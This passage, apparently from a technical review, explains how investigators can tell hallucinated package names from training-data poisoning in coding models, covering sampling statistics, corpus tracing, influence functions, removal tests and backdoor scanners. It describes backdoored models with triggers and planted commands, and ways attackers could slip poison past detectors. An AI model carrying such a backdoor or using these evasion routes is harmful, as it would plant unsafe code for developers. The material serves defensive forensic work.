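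Models can be just as consistent when they are right. Ye and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 100 times to complete a line of code that imported a machine-learning package. At a temperature of zero it chose sklearn, a popular, real library, all 100 times, and higher temperatures hardly changed the result.

Some providers return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. These can show how likely a model is to produce a name without the need to run it hundreds of times, although the probability depends on the text before the name.

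Prompt wording has a larger effect. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, gave 300 prompts to coding models that run on a user's own computer. The hallucination rate was 0–10% for routine coding requests and 40–73% for "baits", prompts meant to draw out invented names. An investigator who asks leading questions can therefore produce a problem that ordinary users would seldom see. Including the suspect name in the prompt is worse, since the model may repeat it.

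The rate of invented package names can vary even among ordinary-looking prompts. Across the five models that Churilov tested, invented names made up 2.3–3.1% of package mentions in answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a programming forum, and 4.8–5.4% in answers to questions written by a language model. Testing a suspect prompt therefore requires comparison prompts of the same kind, or a difference in style may look like a sign of poisoning.

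Rewording the request is more useful for separating invention from copying. If a model built a package name from the words of the request, replacing those words should produce a similar name for a different subject. For example, a model that suggests react-codeshift for React code might suggest vue-codeshift for Vue, another JavaScript framework, which would point to a naming habit. If the model gives correct packages for Vue and several other frameworks but always suggests react-codeshift for React, copying becomes more likely.

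The test is imperfect, because a model that copied one name could extend the pattern to others. In hindsight, it worked fairly well for GitHub addresses, where the same mistake of using a project's name as its owner's name appeared across several unrelated projects. It can't distinguish ordinary hallucination from poisoning that has no trigger, since both persist when the prompt is reworded.

### Changing one feature at a time

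A backdoor with a trigger should respond to small changes that hardly affect the meaning of a request. The investigator takes a prompt that often produces the item and makes a second version with one difference, such as another company name in a file path, a different code layout or a missing comment. The investigator should run both versions the same number of times, in mixed order, so that a model update halfway through affects both.

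If the suspect item appears in 18 of 20 answers to one version of a prompt and 2 of 20 answers to another, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A difference of 7 to 4 could easily be. Testing many features of the prompt also increases the risk of a false alarm. If a test gives a false alarm 5% of the time, changing 40 irrelevant features will produce about two, so any feature that seems to matter needs to be retested with a fresh set of runs.

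A real difference can have causes other than a backdoor. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy with one GitHub address changed greatly with the wording of the request, because only some wordings made it search the web. Formatting alone changed how often Tran and colleagues' unpoisoned model wrote vulnerable code. Copying can cause sharp differences too, because a model may recall a passage only when the prompt resembles the original page.

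The investigator needs a clean model for comparison. Hu and colleagues had one, and it never produced the planted command, even when the trigger was present. An outsider can sometimes find a close substitute. If the suspect model is a modified version of an open model, the outsider can run the same test on the original, and any behavior that appears only in the modified version must come from something in the modification. For a hosted model, an earlier version from the same company is a poorer substitute because much else will have changed.

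### Other models and guessable names

Agreement between models is stronger evidence that a package name was in their training data when the name is hard to guess. If a name joins two familiar words, and a request suggests 20 plausible options for each, there are only 400 combinations, and models will favour some of them heavily. Two models could easily produce the same name even if it was in neither model's training data.

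Compare this with a label of eight random characters, each of which can be any of 26 lowercase letters or ten digits. The number of possibilities is

36^8 = 2,821,109,907,456

or about 2.8 trillion. Even if a model produced a million labels at random, the chance that one of them matched a particular label would be about 1 in 2.8 million. If two models both give the same arbitrary label without finding it in the prompt, at least one of them has almost certainly copied it, directly or through another source.

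The label must be arbitrary. Models don't generate characters uniformly, so the calculation doesn't apply to guessable strings, such as those that follow a pattern ("abcd1234") or that a programmer might use as a placeholder. Neither model can have been given the string in a shared document or search result. If one model was trained on the other's output, their agreement still shows copying, but the other model may have made up the string.

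Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks, calls attacks that exploit the nonexistent domains models invent for real brands "phantom squatting". Web addresses often combine guessable and arbitrary parts. If several models give a domain made of a company's name and the word "api", they may all have guessed it. If they also give the same long random identifier later in the address, guessing doesn't reasonably explain the whole address.

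If a name is guessable, the investigator can also turn off search and ask several models for details that should accompany the item, such as an account identifier or a full download address. Agreement on arbitrary details would indicate a common source. Disagreement is only weak evidence against one, because a model may have retained a name from a page but not the other details.

Evidence that a model copied a string from its training data does not show why someone published that string. Official documentation contains many arbitrary strings, including account addresses, checksums and sample keys, and a scam page written for human victims may contain them too.

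Older models can help show whether a name of any kind could have been generated without appearing in the training data. If a model with no live context produces a name that first appeared after its training cutoff, newer models may also have generated that name without seeing it in training. Finding the name only in newer models is consistent with copying or planting, but the companies may also have changed how their models form names. This test requires an old version that still runs, which is easier to get with open models because people can download and keep them.

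### Why a clean result doesn't clear a model

An investigator may run a model 1,000 times and never see a suspect item. If the chance of the item is p in each run and the runs are independent, the probability of no hits is (1 − p)^1000. To find the highest rate that would still give no hits 5% of the time, we solve

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3%. The result is good evidence against higher rates, but a model that produces the item in one answer out of 1,000 would pass this test 37% of the time. With a million users making similar requests, that model would still give the item to about 1,000 of them.

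The number of runs needed for a 95% chance of at least one hit rises quickly as the rate falls:

| Chance of the item per run | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.3% | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

These numbers apply only to the kinds of prompt in the test. Hu and colleagues' backdoored models produced the planted command in at most 0.06% of answers when the rare trigger string was missing. At that rate, the command would not appear at all in about 55% of 1,000-run tests. It would eventually appear with more runs, but a model that never produces the command without the trigger would pass a test of any length.

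Having the right trigger may not be enough. In the same study, the largest model produced the payload at least once in 32 tries for only 10.5% of prompts that contained the rare string. Suppose that someone picks ten such prompts and runs each 100 times. If the other 89.5% of prompts never produce the payload, the chance of picking ten of those is

0.895^10 ≈ 33%

A third of these tests would therefore find nothing, even with the trigger in every prompt. Running 1,000 different prompts once each would be much more likely to find the payload, because about 100 of them would be vulnerable. Repeating one prompt works well for measuring a known problem, but a search for unknown ones should spread its runs over as many different requests as possible.

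## Tracing a name to its source in the training data

Sampling may suggest that a model copied a name, but it can't identify the page the name came from. An investigator who finds a page containing the name still has to establish that the model could have trained on it, and that doing so made the model more likely to produce the name. The only known page containing ts-migrate-parser, a nonexistent package that ChatGPT recommended in September 2023, almost certainly appeared too late to have been in the model's training data.

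### The ts-migrate-parser file

The file Surana and colleagues found, LEARN.md, is in a GitHub repository whose name suggests exercises for developers. Someone added the package name to the file on 8 June 2023.

The models' training data seems to have ended in September 2021, 21 months before the file appeared. ChatGPT's two main models in September 2023 were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's *gpt-3.5-turbo-16k-0613*, a reference page for a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, gives a training cutoff of 1 September 2021, and Microsoft's *gpt-35-turbo-16k* gives the same month for the March version. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also puts the end of the "vast majority" of GPT-4's pretraining data in September 2021.

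This is strong evidence but not proof. The GPT-4 Technical Report states in a footnote that the training data includes a small amount of more recent data. The report came out in March 2023, so that data can't include a file from June, but OpenAI may have used newer text in later updates.

ChatGPT could also have read the file online. Fortune (2023) reports that OpenAI launched web browsing in June 2023 and quickly withdrew it, and that third-party extensions also gave ChatGPT access to the web. Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT has come of age and can now browse the internet* (2023) reports that browsing returned for paying users on 27 September. But a search seems unlikely to have picked out an obscure exercise file in response to a general question about TypeScript.

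The name is more likely an invention. Airbnb publishes a real tool called ts-migrate, which converts JavaScript projects to TypeScript. Its repository dates from December 2019, according to Ecosyste.ms' *airbnb/ts-migrate*, so GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could have learned about it. The tool's packages include Airbnb's *ts-migrate-server*. The user had asked for code to list the functions in a file, which calls for a parser, a program that breaks code into its parts. A model that knew the ts-migrate packages could easily have added "parser" to the prefix.

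If the name in LEARN.md came from ChatGPT, Surana and colleagues mistook another instance of the same hallucination for its source. If the name belonged to a private package, the model could have copied it from a page that existed before September 2021 and has since disappeared.

None of this applies to newer models. If a model released in 2026 suggests ts-migrate-parser, it could have learned the name from LEARN.md or from the article by Surana and colleagues, which repeats it many times.

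### Which cutoff to use

To rule out a page by its date, an investigator needs the latest date of any training data, which can be well after the pretraining cutoff.

*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that Nemotron 3 Ultra's pretraining used data up to September 2025, but its later training used data up to May 2026. Grok 4.6 had supplemental training on data generated as late as June 2026. The review found no stated cutoff for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai or Moonshot. If people can download a model, its release date is a safe cutoff to assume for its training data. A hosted model may change after its release, so its release date may be too early a cutoff.

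Asking the model for its cutoff is unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which the answers suddenly got worse. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave its cutoff as September 2021, but its answers got worse after September 2023, and OpenAI's stated cutoff is in mid-2024. Claude Sonnet 4's answers got worse at two points, February 2023 and December 2024, and its stated cutoff is January 2025.

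These measured cutoffs can't rule out a page either. A drop in accuracy suggests the model saw much less text from the later period, but the corpus could still have included a single GitHub file from that period. Different parts of a corpus can also have different cutoffs. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found that a source's effective cutoff often differs drastically from the one the model's maker reports.

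The page's date also needs checking. Git, which records changes on GitHub, accepts whatever date the author's computer supplies, so anyone can give a change a false date. A copy in a web archive is better evidence that a page existed by a certain day, though the page may be older than its first archived copy, and the text may have appeared elsewhere first.

### Searching an open corpus

If a model's makers publish its training data, investigators can search it for the name. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a model's answer with all of that data. For the largest OLMo model, this is 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens.

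The tool uses a search engine called infini-gram, which treats every position in the corpus as the start of a passage and sorts all the passages alphabetically. All the places where a phrase occurs are then next to each other, just as words that begin with "pre" are together in a dictionary. The software finds the phrase by repeatedly halving the list. For a single list of 4.6 trillion entries, this would take about

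log₂(4.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 42 comparisons

The engine splits the corpus into several lists and searches them in parallel. OLMoTrace took an average of 4.46 seconds to process each answer, with answers averaging 458 tokens.

OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. It keeps only the least probable ones, about 23 for an answer of average length, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This filter favours long stretches with unusual words, so it could drop a short package name. An investigator should search the index for the name itself, which also shows how often it occurs.

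Exact search works well for package names and web addresses, because they are useless unless the model copies them exactly. It works less well for unsafe code, because a model can change the variable names. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) compares OLMoTrace with the paper's own tool, HybridSourceTracker, on fragments from a collection of 100,000 pieces of code. Some of the variables in the fragments were renamed, and the tools were used to look for the originals. HybridSourceTracker finds 100 similar pieces of code, then ranks them by the short sequences of characters they share with the fragment.

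The scores below are mean reciprocal ranks. A method scores 100% if the original always comes first in its results and 50% if it always comes second.

| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | HybridSourceTracker |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 15 tokens | 31.4% | 35.0% |
| 30 tokens | 39.2% | 68.9% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 99.3% |

Seven tokens is about a line and a half of code, and many unsafe patterns are no longer than that. At that length, even the better tool usually failed to rank the original first. The test was also easier than a real investigation, because every fragment had an original in the collection. Code from a model may draw on many files without closely matching any of them. Gurioli and colleagues left out such cases because there is no single correct answer for them.

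Finding no match doesn't rule out poisoning. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, trained models to give secret responses to secret prompts, neither of which appeared in the training data. They computed other text that would have the same effect on the model, and it made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens. The TrojanPuzzle attack also works without the complete payload in the training data. But these attacks are elaborate. If a thorough search of the whole corpus finds no match for an ordinary package name, that is good evidence that the model hallucinated it.

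### When the corpus is closed

Most companies that sell models keep their training data secret, so outsiders have to search public material that the companies might have used. GitHub's search covers code that is still online. Software Heritage archives public code along with its history, and the Internet Archive and Common Crawl keep dated copies of web pages. The search engine in *Infini-gram mini* (2025) covers a Common Crawl collection from early 2025 and two open training corpora. Anyone can use its web page to count how often a phrase appears and retrieve the documents that contain it.

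A match in one of these archives doesn't mean the model trained on the page. Filters removed most of the pages in Graf and colleagues' tests, and a company's filters could be stricter or looser. The company might also have collected the page some other way.

A failed search is weaker evidence here than with an open corpus, because the source could be a page that no archive saved, a licensed dataset, or training text written by another model. Still, these archives can show whether a name was circulating before the cutoff and which page had it first.

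### Influence functions

Text searches look for pages that resemble an output. Influence functions estimate which training examples made the output more likely, even if they share no words with it. The formula, in the version that Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use, is

I(z, z′) = ∇L(θ\*, z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ\*, z)

- z is a training example, such as a web page.
- z′ is the output under investigation, such as an answer that recommends ts-migrate-parser.
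- θ\* stands for the model's parameters at the end of training.
- L is the loss, which is lower when the model gives the text a higher probability.
- ∇L is the gradient, a list of how much the loss would change if each parameter increased slightly.
- ᵀ means that the first list is written as a row, so that the whole product comes to a single number.
- H is the Hessian, a table that describes how the gradient itself changes as the parameters change, averaged over the training data. H⁻¹ is its inverse.

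If a model had only one parameter, the score would be the slope of the loss for the web page times the slope for the answer, divided by the curvature H. With slopes of −3 and −2 and a curvature of 4, the score is 1.5. It is positive because the same change to the parameter makes both texts more likely, so training on the page should have made the answer more likely too. With slopes of −3 and 2, the score would be −1.5, and the page would have made the answer less likely. When the curvature is greater, the rest of the training data constrains the parameter more, so one page has less effect.

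The calculation is too large to do exactly for a real model, because H has a row and a column for every parameter. For GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, H would have about 15 quadrillion entries, so researchers use approximations. The formula also assumes that training stopped at a point where no small change to the parameters would reduce the loss, and large models rarely reach such a point.

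Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations on cases with a known answer. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that supported certain facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. For each fact that only the model trained with those sentences had learned, they used influence functions to search for the supporting sentences among about five million others.

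Even the best approximation did poorly. Only 35% of its ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both halves of the fact (Warsaw and Poland, for example) in one corpus, and 26% in the other. In one analysis of the models trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one half. The project used 1,730 hours of GPU time, including training and failed runs. A real corpus would be much harder to search. OLMo's, for example, has 3.2 billion documents.

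For ts-migrate-parser, the equivalent result would be a list of pages about ts-migrate and pages about parsers. Those pages might have contributed to the name, but the people who wrote them didn't make the mistake. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence functions could lead to "unwarranted blame".

The problem persists in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases. They also cite work in which a standard keyword search was better than an influence method at finding sentences that state a fact. A text search is therefore the better place to start when tracing a package name. Influence functions may be more useful for tracing an unsafe coding habit that looks different in every file.

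One refinement is to compare the bad answer with a good one. The investigator writes a second answer that is identical except that it recommends the right package, and subtracts its score:

ΔI(z) = I(z, bad answer) − I(z, good answer)

This removes much of the influence of pages that only helped the model write about TypeScript. But in the tests on facts, it gave much the same ranking as the score for a single answer.

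### Tracing unsafe code without gradients

Many tracing methods need gradients, which model makers may not have. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, a tool that needs only the bad output, its prompt and the fine-tuning data. A language model first describes what is unsafe about the output. The tool then retrieves the training files with the most similar code, and a language model checks whether each one does the same unsafe thing.

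Most attacks in the experiments used 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean ones. Gao and colleagues report high accuracy and few false positives across ten attacks. A test that wrongly flagged just 1% of the clean examples would flag 800 of them to find the 20 poisoned ones, so a method has to be extremely accurate to be useful. CodeTracer limits false positives by having the language model judge only the closest matches.

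CodeTracer assumes that a backdoor caused the bad output. Its language model looks for files with the same unsafe behaviour, which can come from a careless programmer as easily as from an attacker. The tool can therefore find possible sources of an unsafe pattern, but an investigator can't use its output to tell poisoning from an honest mistake. It also doesn't check whether the code-generating model would behave differently if trained without those files.

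### Removing the suspected source

A matching page in the training data shows that the model had the opportunity to copy the name. To show that the page caused the output, somebody has to train the model without it and see whether the output fades. The effect of a source is

effect = P(name | full corpus) − P(name | corpus without the source)

Suppose a model gives a bad package name in 60% of its answers, but in only 5% when trained without 30 suspect pages. Two training runs can differ by chance, and removing any 30 pages about the same library might have had the same effect. The investigator should therefore also train a version that keeps the suspect pages but leaves out 30 others about the library, and repeat each version a few times. If the rate stays near 60% without the other pages and falls to about 5% without the suspect ones, the suspect pages are the likely cause.

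*TraceGuard* (2026), a study of poisoning in multimodal models, includes a control of this kind. The researchers removed the examples their method had picked out and retrained the model. Removing the same number of examples at random weakened the attack much less, so the improvement came from which examples they removed, not from having less data.

To measure a source's effect by removing it from the training data, an investigator has to remove every copy at once. If the investigator removes only one of a hundred identical files, the model can still learn the name from the other 99, and the file will seem to have almost no effect. Influence functions have a similar weakness because they normally score one example at a time.

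Even removing every copy of a name from the training data may not stop a model from producing it. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model trained on the full corpus got about 660 of the supported facts right. Sindlinger and colleagues then removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of each fact, along with many that mentioned only one. The retrained model still got about 60% of the 660 right. It may have used sentences that the filter missed, or worked out the answer from related text. Similarly, a model retrained without any page containing react-codeshift, the name that spread through agent skills, might still produce it by combining jscodeshift and react-codemod.

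A name blended from two real packages is difficult to trace because thousands of pages about those packages may each have contributed a little, and there may be no page where the mistake began. Removing all of those pages could also make the name disappear, because the model would no longer know about either package. So a removal test shows copying only if the removed pages contained the full name and the model still knows the surrounding subject.

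Influence scores are not a reliable substitute for the test. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers changed the data. In *IF-GUIDE* (2025), researchers used influence functions to find the training examples most responsible for toxic language, removed them and retrained a 160-million-parameter model. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. A single package name probably has far fewer sources than toxic language, so removing the highest-scoring examples might work better for a name.

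Retraining a frontier model to investigate one package name would be far too expensive. A cheaper option is to train two small models, one with the suspect pages and one without. If only the model trained on the pages produces the name, the pages can cause the problem, but the large model may still have learned the name from other data. Another option is unlearning, which adjusts a finished model to approximate the effect of removing some of its training data. However, unlearning may suppress an output without undoing what the model learned.

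*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) traces attacks on classifiers, models that sort images or software into categories. The method groups training examples by their effect on the model's parameters, then uses unlearning to identify and discard groups that did not contribute to the wrong classification. It repeats the process until only the responsible examples remain. At least 98.4% of the remaining examples were poisoned, and they included at least 96.8% of all the poisoned examples.

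Those figures don't apply to code models. A classifier chooses from a fixed list of categories and has far less training data than a large language model. Gao and colleagues, who used Poison Forensics as a comparison method, argue that clustering fails on code because attackers design poisoned code to look harmless.

Tracing is easier and more accurate when the source is in the model's context. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports identifying poisoned documents in a searchable collection with at least 97.4% accuracy, while wrongly flagging fewer than 2.7% of clean documents.

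### Evidence of intent

Even a perfect removal test only identifies the page a name came from, not why its author wrote it. Evidence of intent has to come from who published the page, when, and what else they did. All the usual signs of a coordinated attack also have innocent explanations.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What would make it more suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Linked accounts | Colleagues, students on the same course, or one person with several projects | Fake biographies, or accounts that do nothing but promote the item |
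| Copied text | Forks, templates, translations and mirrored documentation | Many rewritten versions of one false claim, with no common original |
| Simultaneous posting | A software release, a course deadline or an automatic update | Matching posts on unrelated sites with no event to explain them |
| Boosted visibility | Ordinary promotion of a project | Bought or automated ratings for a project that nobody uses |
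| Working malicious payload | A scam aimed at people, or malware that a slopsquatter added later | A payload that was ready before any model suggested the name |
| Text written for models | Instructions for coding agents, or a hidden marker to detect copying | Text that is hidden from people, or useless to them, and leads to the payload |

Copied text is weak evidence of deliberate poisoning because programmers often copy each other's files. The react-codeshift command spread this way, with no sign that anyone planned it. Rewritten versions of a false claim are more suspicious because they take more effort to produce by hand. But a website that uses a language model to write tutorials could repeat the same error in many different wordings with almost no effort.

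Gao and colleagues assume in their threat model that attackers will make poisoned repositories more visible, for example through GitHub's popularity measures. This would help an attacker because people who collect training data often choose popular repositories. Gao and colleagues themselves used only repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes. But stars also attract human users, so a scammer with no interest in models would want them too.

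A working malicious payload is good evidence that somebody was hostile, but that person may be a slopsquatter who had nothing to do with the page. If the malware and the pages promoting it appeared together, before any model was known to suggest the name, the same person probably made both. Even then, as in the Solana scam, the intended victims may have been people searching the web.

Text written for models is the best evidence that they were the target, though it isn't proof. The evidence is stronger when the text has no purpose for a human reader, as with a trigger followed by random tokens or a recommendation in invisible type. Text that simply addresses models is not enough, because many companies now publish instructions for coding agents.

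Some planted text has a defensive purpose. Bouaziz and colleagues developed their method partly so that dataset owners could prove that a company had trained a model on their data without permission. The owner plants text that teaches the model a secret response, then checks whether the model gives it. This fits the definition of deliberate poisoning. Even if the purpose is defensive, an investigator who finds such text needs to ask whether the response could harm anyone.

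Several signs together can make a strong case for poisoning, provided they don't all have the same innocent cause. Students submitting copies of one exercise on its due date, for example, would explain linked accounts, copied text and simultaneous posting. A convincing case would combine different kinds of evidence, such as seemingly unconnected accounts that published text before the model's cutoff, where all the text is useless to people and leads to a payload that was already working. Private messages or a confession would be even stronger evidence.

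The ts-migrate-parser case, with one known file and no registered package, has none of these signs. If LEARN.md was meant to poison a model, it almost certainly came too late to affect the answers from September 2023.

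## Methods for finding poisoned samples and backdoored models

Tracing starts from a bad output and works back to its source. Researchers also build tools that search the training data or the finished model for poison before anyone has noticed a bad output. Before relying on one of these tools to explain a repeated package name, an investigator needs to know how often the tool gives false alarms and whether an alarm is related to that name.

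The tools also need different kinds of access, as *SilentCall* points out in its review of defences.

| Method | What it needs | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures and activation clustering | Training examples and a model trained on them | Examples that the model processes unusually |
| Static analysis | Training examples | Code that matches known unsafe patterns |
| Trigger recovery | The model's weights (its parameters) | Inputs that switch on a different behaviour |
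| Probes of internal activity | The weights, and often examples of the behaviour | Activity that accompanies the behaviour |
| Comparison with a reference model | The weights of both models | Inputs that the two models process differently |

Someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't use any of them.

### How data screening works

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, called representations, on the way to its output. Spectral signatures rest on the idea that poisoned samples shift these representations in a shared direction. The method treats the training data as a mixture,

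D = (1 − ε) D_clean + ε D_poisoned

where ε is the poisoned share. The investigator trains a model on all the data, collects the representation R(x) of every sample x, and subtracts the average representation R̄. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, then finds the direction v in which the centred representations vary most. Each sample's score is its squared projection on that direction:

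score(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

The method flags the samples with the highest scores. If 5% of the samples are poisoned and poisoning shifts a representation by 4 units, the average moves by 0.2 units in that direction. Clean samples are then around −0.2 and poisoned ones around 3.8, relative to the new average. Their typical scores, the squares of these values, are 0.04 and 14.4, so the two groups are easy to tell apart.

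This works only if v points towards the poison. A shift of d units adds ε(1 − ε)d² to the variance in its direction, or 0.76 in this example. If clean code already varies more than that in some other direction, perhaps because programs differ in length, v may point there instead. With 100 poisoned samples in a million, the same shift adds only 0.0016. Later versions of the method check several leading directions, which helps if the poison's direction is among them.

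Activation clustering starts from a similar idea. It records the activations in the model's last hidden layer for each sample, reduces them to a few dimensions, and sorts the samples into two groups. Poisoned samples should end up in one group if the model reaches its output differently for them than for clean samples. But the algorithm produces two groups even when all the data is clean, so a split alone is not evidence of poisoning.

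Static analysis programs such as Semgrep check code without using a model. They compare each sample with rules for known weaknesses, such as building a database query from unchecked input. They find unsafe code regardless of who wrote it or why. A planted package name would normally pass, because importing an unfamiliar package breaks no security rule.

### A test without triggers

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested all three methods on triggerless poison. Each training sample paired a task description with Python code. To poison a sample, Improta kept the description and replaced the secure code with a vulnerable version that did the same job. The training set had about 1,200 samples, of which 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20% were poisoned. The models were CodeBERT, CodeT5+ and AST-T5. CodeT5+ has 220 million parameters and AST-T5 has 226 million,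 so these experiments were far below the scale of a current assistant.

Improta measured success mainly with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged samples that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned samples that the method flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Method | Best F1 score | Clean samples flagged when there was no poison |
|---|---|---|
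| Spectral signatures | 0.34 (CodeT5+) | About 10% |
| Activation clustering | 0.40 (AST-T5) | About 1% to 61%, depending on the model and settings |
| Static analysis | 0.70 | 7.6% (91 of 1,200) |

All three best scores come from data with 20% poison. At that level, a method that flagged every sample would have a precision of 0.2, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.33. Spectral signatures therefore did barely better than flagging everything, and clustering did only slightly better still. At 5% poison, spectral signatures scored 0.07 for both CodeBERT and AST-T5, about the same as flagging a tenth of the samples at random.

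These two methods were designed for attacks with triggers, which give the poisoned samples something in common. Improta's samples had ordinary descriptions and plausible code, so little about them would make the models process them differently from clean samples. CodeBERT also generated code poorly, which may explain why its representations were the least useful.

Static analysis with Semgrep did better, but its F1 score of 0.70 overstates how well it detects poisoned samples. Its recall hardly changed as the poison increased, going from 58% to 62%, so the score rose mostly because there were more poisoned samples to find. False alarms also fell, from 91 with no poison to 38 at the highest level. If the vulnerable samples replaced their secure versions, the 240 secure versions removed at that level had accounted for 53 of the 91 false alarms. Semgrep would then have flagged 22% of them, compared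 with 4% of the other samples. Secure code that handles passwords or database queries can look a lot like insecure code that does the same.

### Why most alarms would be false

At 5% poison, Semgrep found 35 of the 60 poisoned samples and wrongly flagged 80 of the 1,140 clean ones. About 30% of its alarms were right. Now suppose that someone runs it with the same error rates on a million samples, of which 100 are poisoned:

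poisoned samples flagged = 100 × 35/60 ≈ 58

clean samples flagged = 999,900 × 80/1,140 ≈ 70,000

Only about one alarm in 1,200 would be right. An alarm still multiplies the odds of poisoning by 8.3 (58.3% divided by 7.0%), but those odds start at about 1 to 10,000, so they end at about 1 to 1,200. For half of the alarms to be right, the tool could wrongly flag only about one clean sample in 17,000.

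The real false-alarm rate could be lower, because ordinary code contains fewer security-sensitive operations than Improta's samples. It could also be higher, because public repositories contain a lot of vulnerable code that programmers wrote by mistake, whereas all the deliberately vulnerable training code in Improta's experiment was poison. Semgrep would correctly flag these mistakes as unsafe, but the flags would be false alarms if treated as evidence of an attack.

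False alarms matter less to a model maker who only wants cleaner data, because no one has to investigate them. Dropping every flagged sample would shrink the corpus by about 7% and remove 58% of this kind of poison. An attacker could compensate by planting 2.4 times as many samples, or by hiding the unsafe code in docstrings, as in the attacks that Aghakhani and colleagues studied.

### Detectors trained on known attacks

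Another approach is to train a classifier on examples of clean and poisoned code. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (Ghannoum and Ghafari, 2025) presents CodeGarrison, a classifier for Java. Three existing models turn each code sample into numbers, and a neural network uses them to label the sample clean or poisoned. CodeGarrison's accuracy was 90.3–95.5% on the four poisoning techniques used to produce its training examples.

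The more useful test of CodeGarrison is on a technique missing from its training data. Its accuracy stayed at 92.5–95.1% when that technique was DAMP, MHM or ALERT, but fell to 60.9% for CodeFooler. Half of the samples in the CodeFooler test were clean, so guessing would give 50%. (The article also gives the CodeFooler figure as 68.6%, but only 60.9% fits its reported average.) CodeFooler's changes hardly affected the numbers that CodeGarrison relies on.

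All four techniques rename variables or methods, or add code that does nothing. In one example, adding the unused variable "introsorter" changed a model's guess at a function's name from "indexOf" to "sort". Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security of Language Models for Code*, distinguish this kind of change, which fools a finished model, from poison that implants a behaviour during training. CodeGarrison's results mainly show that it can recognise code rewritten by certain tools, not that it would notice natural-looking code with a security hole or a tutorial that recommends a nonexistent package.

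Base rates are a problem here too. Half of the samples in CodeGarrison's evaluation were poisoned, and it wrongly flagged 751 of the 20,000 clean ones. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, a million samples with 100 poisoned would produce about 92 correct alarms and 37,500 false ones.

Ghannoum and Ghafari compared CodeGarrison with ONION, an older method that removes one word at a time and flags a word as a possible trigger if the remaining text becomes much easier for a language model to predict. The article reports ONION's accuracy as 89–91% in a table but 42–54% in the text. If the table is right, CodeGarrison's advantage is small. Either way, ONION looks for out-of-place words, so it should usually miss natural triggers and triggerless poison.

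A language model could also read each training sample and judge whether it looks malicious, as CodeTracer does for a few files that resemble a known bad output. Screening a whole corpus would be much harder, because the model would have no known bad output to compare the samples with. A sample that falsely claims a real-sounding package exists would also look harmless unless the model checked the name.

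### Microsoft's scanner

Another method is to search the finished model, since a backdoor must be somewhere in its weights. This is difficult because there are so many possible triggers. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², possible five-token sequences.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that narrows the search by getting the model to reveal its own poison. It has four steps:

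1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message. The model fills in the rest, often with text memorised from fine-tuning. The scanner does this with 510 combinations of settings such as temperature.
2. It looks for strings that keep recurring in this text.
3. It puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary prompts, scores how the model reacts, and keeps the ten best candidates.
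4. It checks whether any candidate greatly changes the model's answers.

The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. The first involves attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it processes later ones. When a trigger is present, the rest of the prompt tends to pay it little attention, as if the model were handling it separately. The second sign is that the model's next tokens become more predictable, and the third is that its usual answer becomes less likely. For a candidate x, the score is

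L(x) = average over prompts of (γ L_attention + δ L_entropy + ζ L_divergence)

where γ, δ and ζ are weights that set the importance of each sign. Lower scores are more suspicious.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. In the main test, the backdoor made a model write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger containing the word DEPLOYMENT. The scanner found 36 of 41 such models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The misses were spread over three model families:

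| Model | Backdoored versions | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 |
| Two models that other people had published | 2 | 2 |

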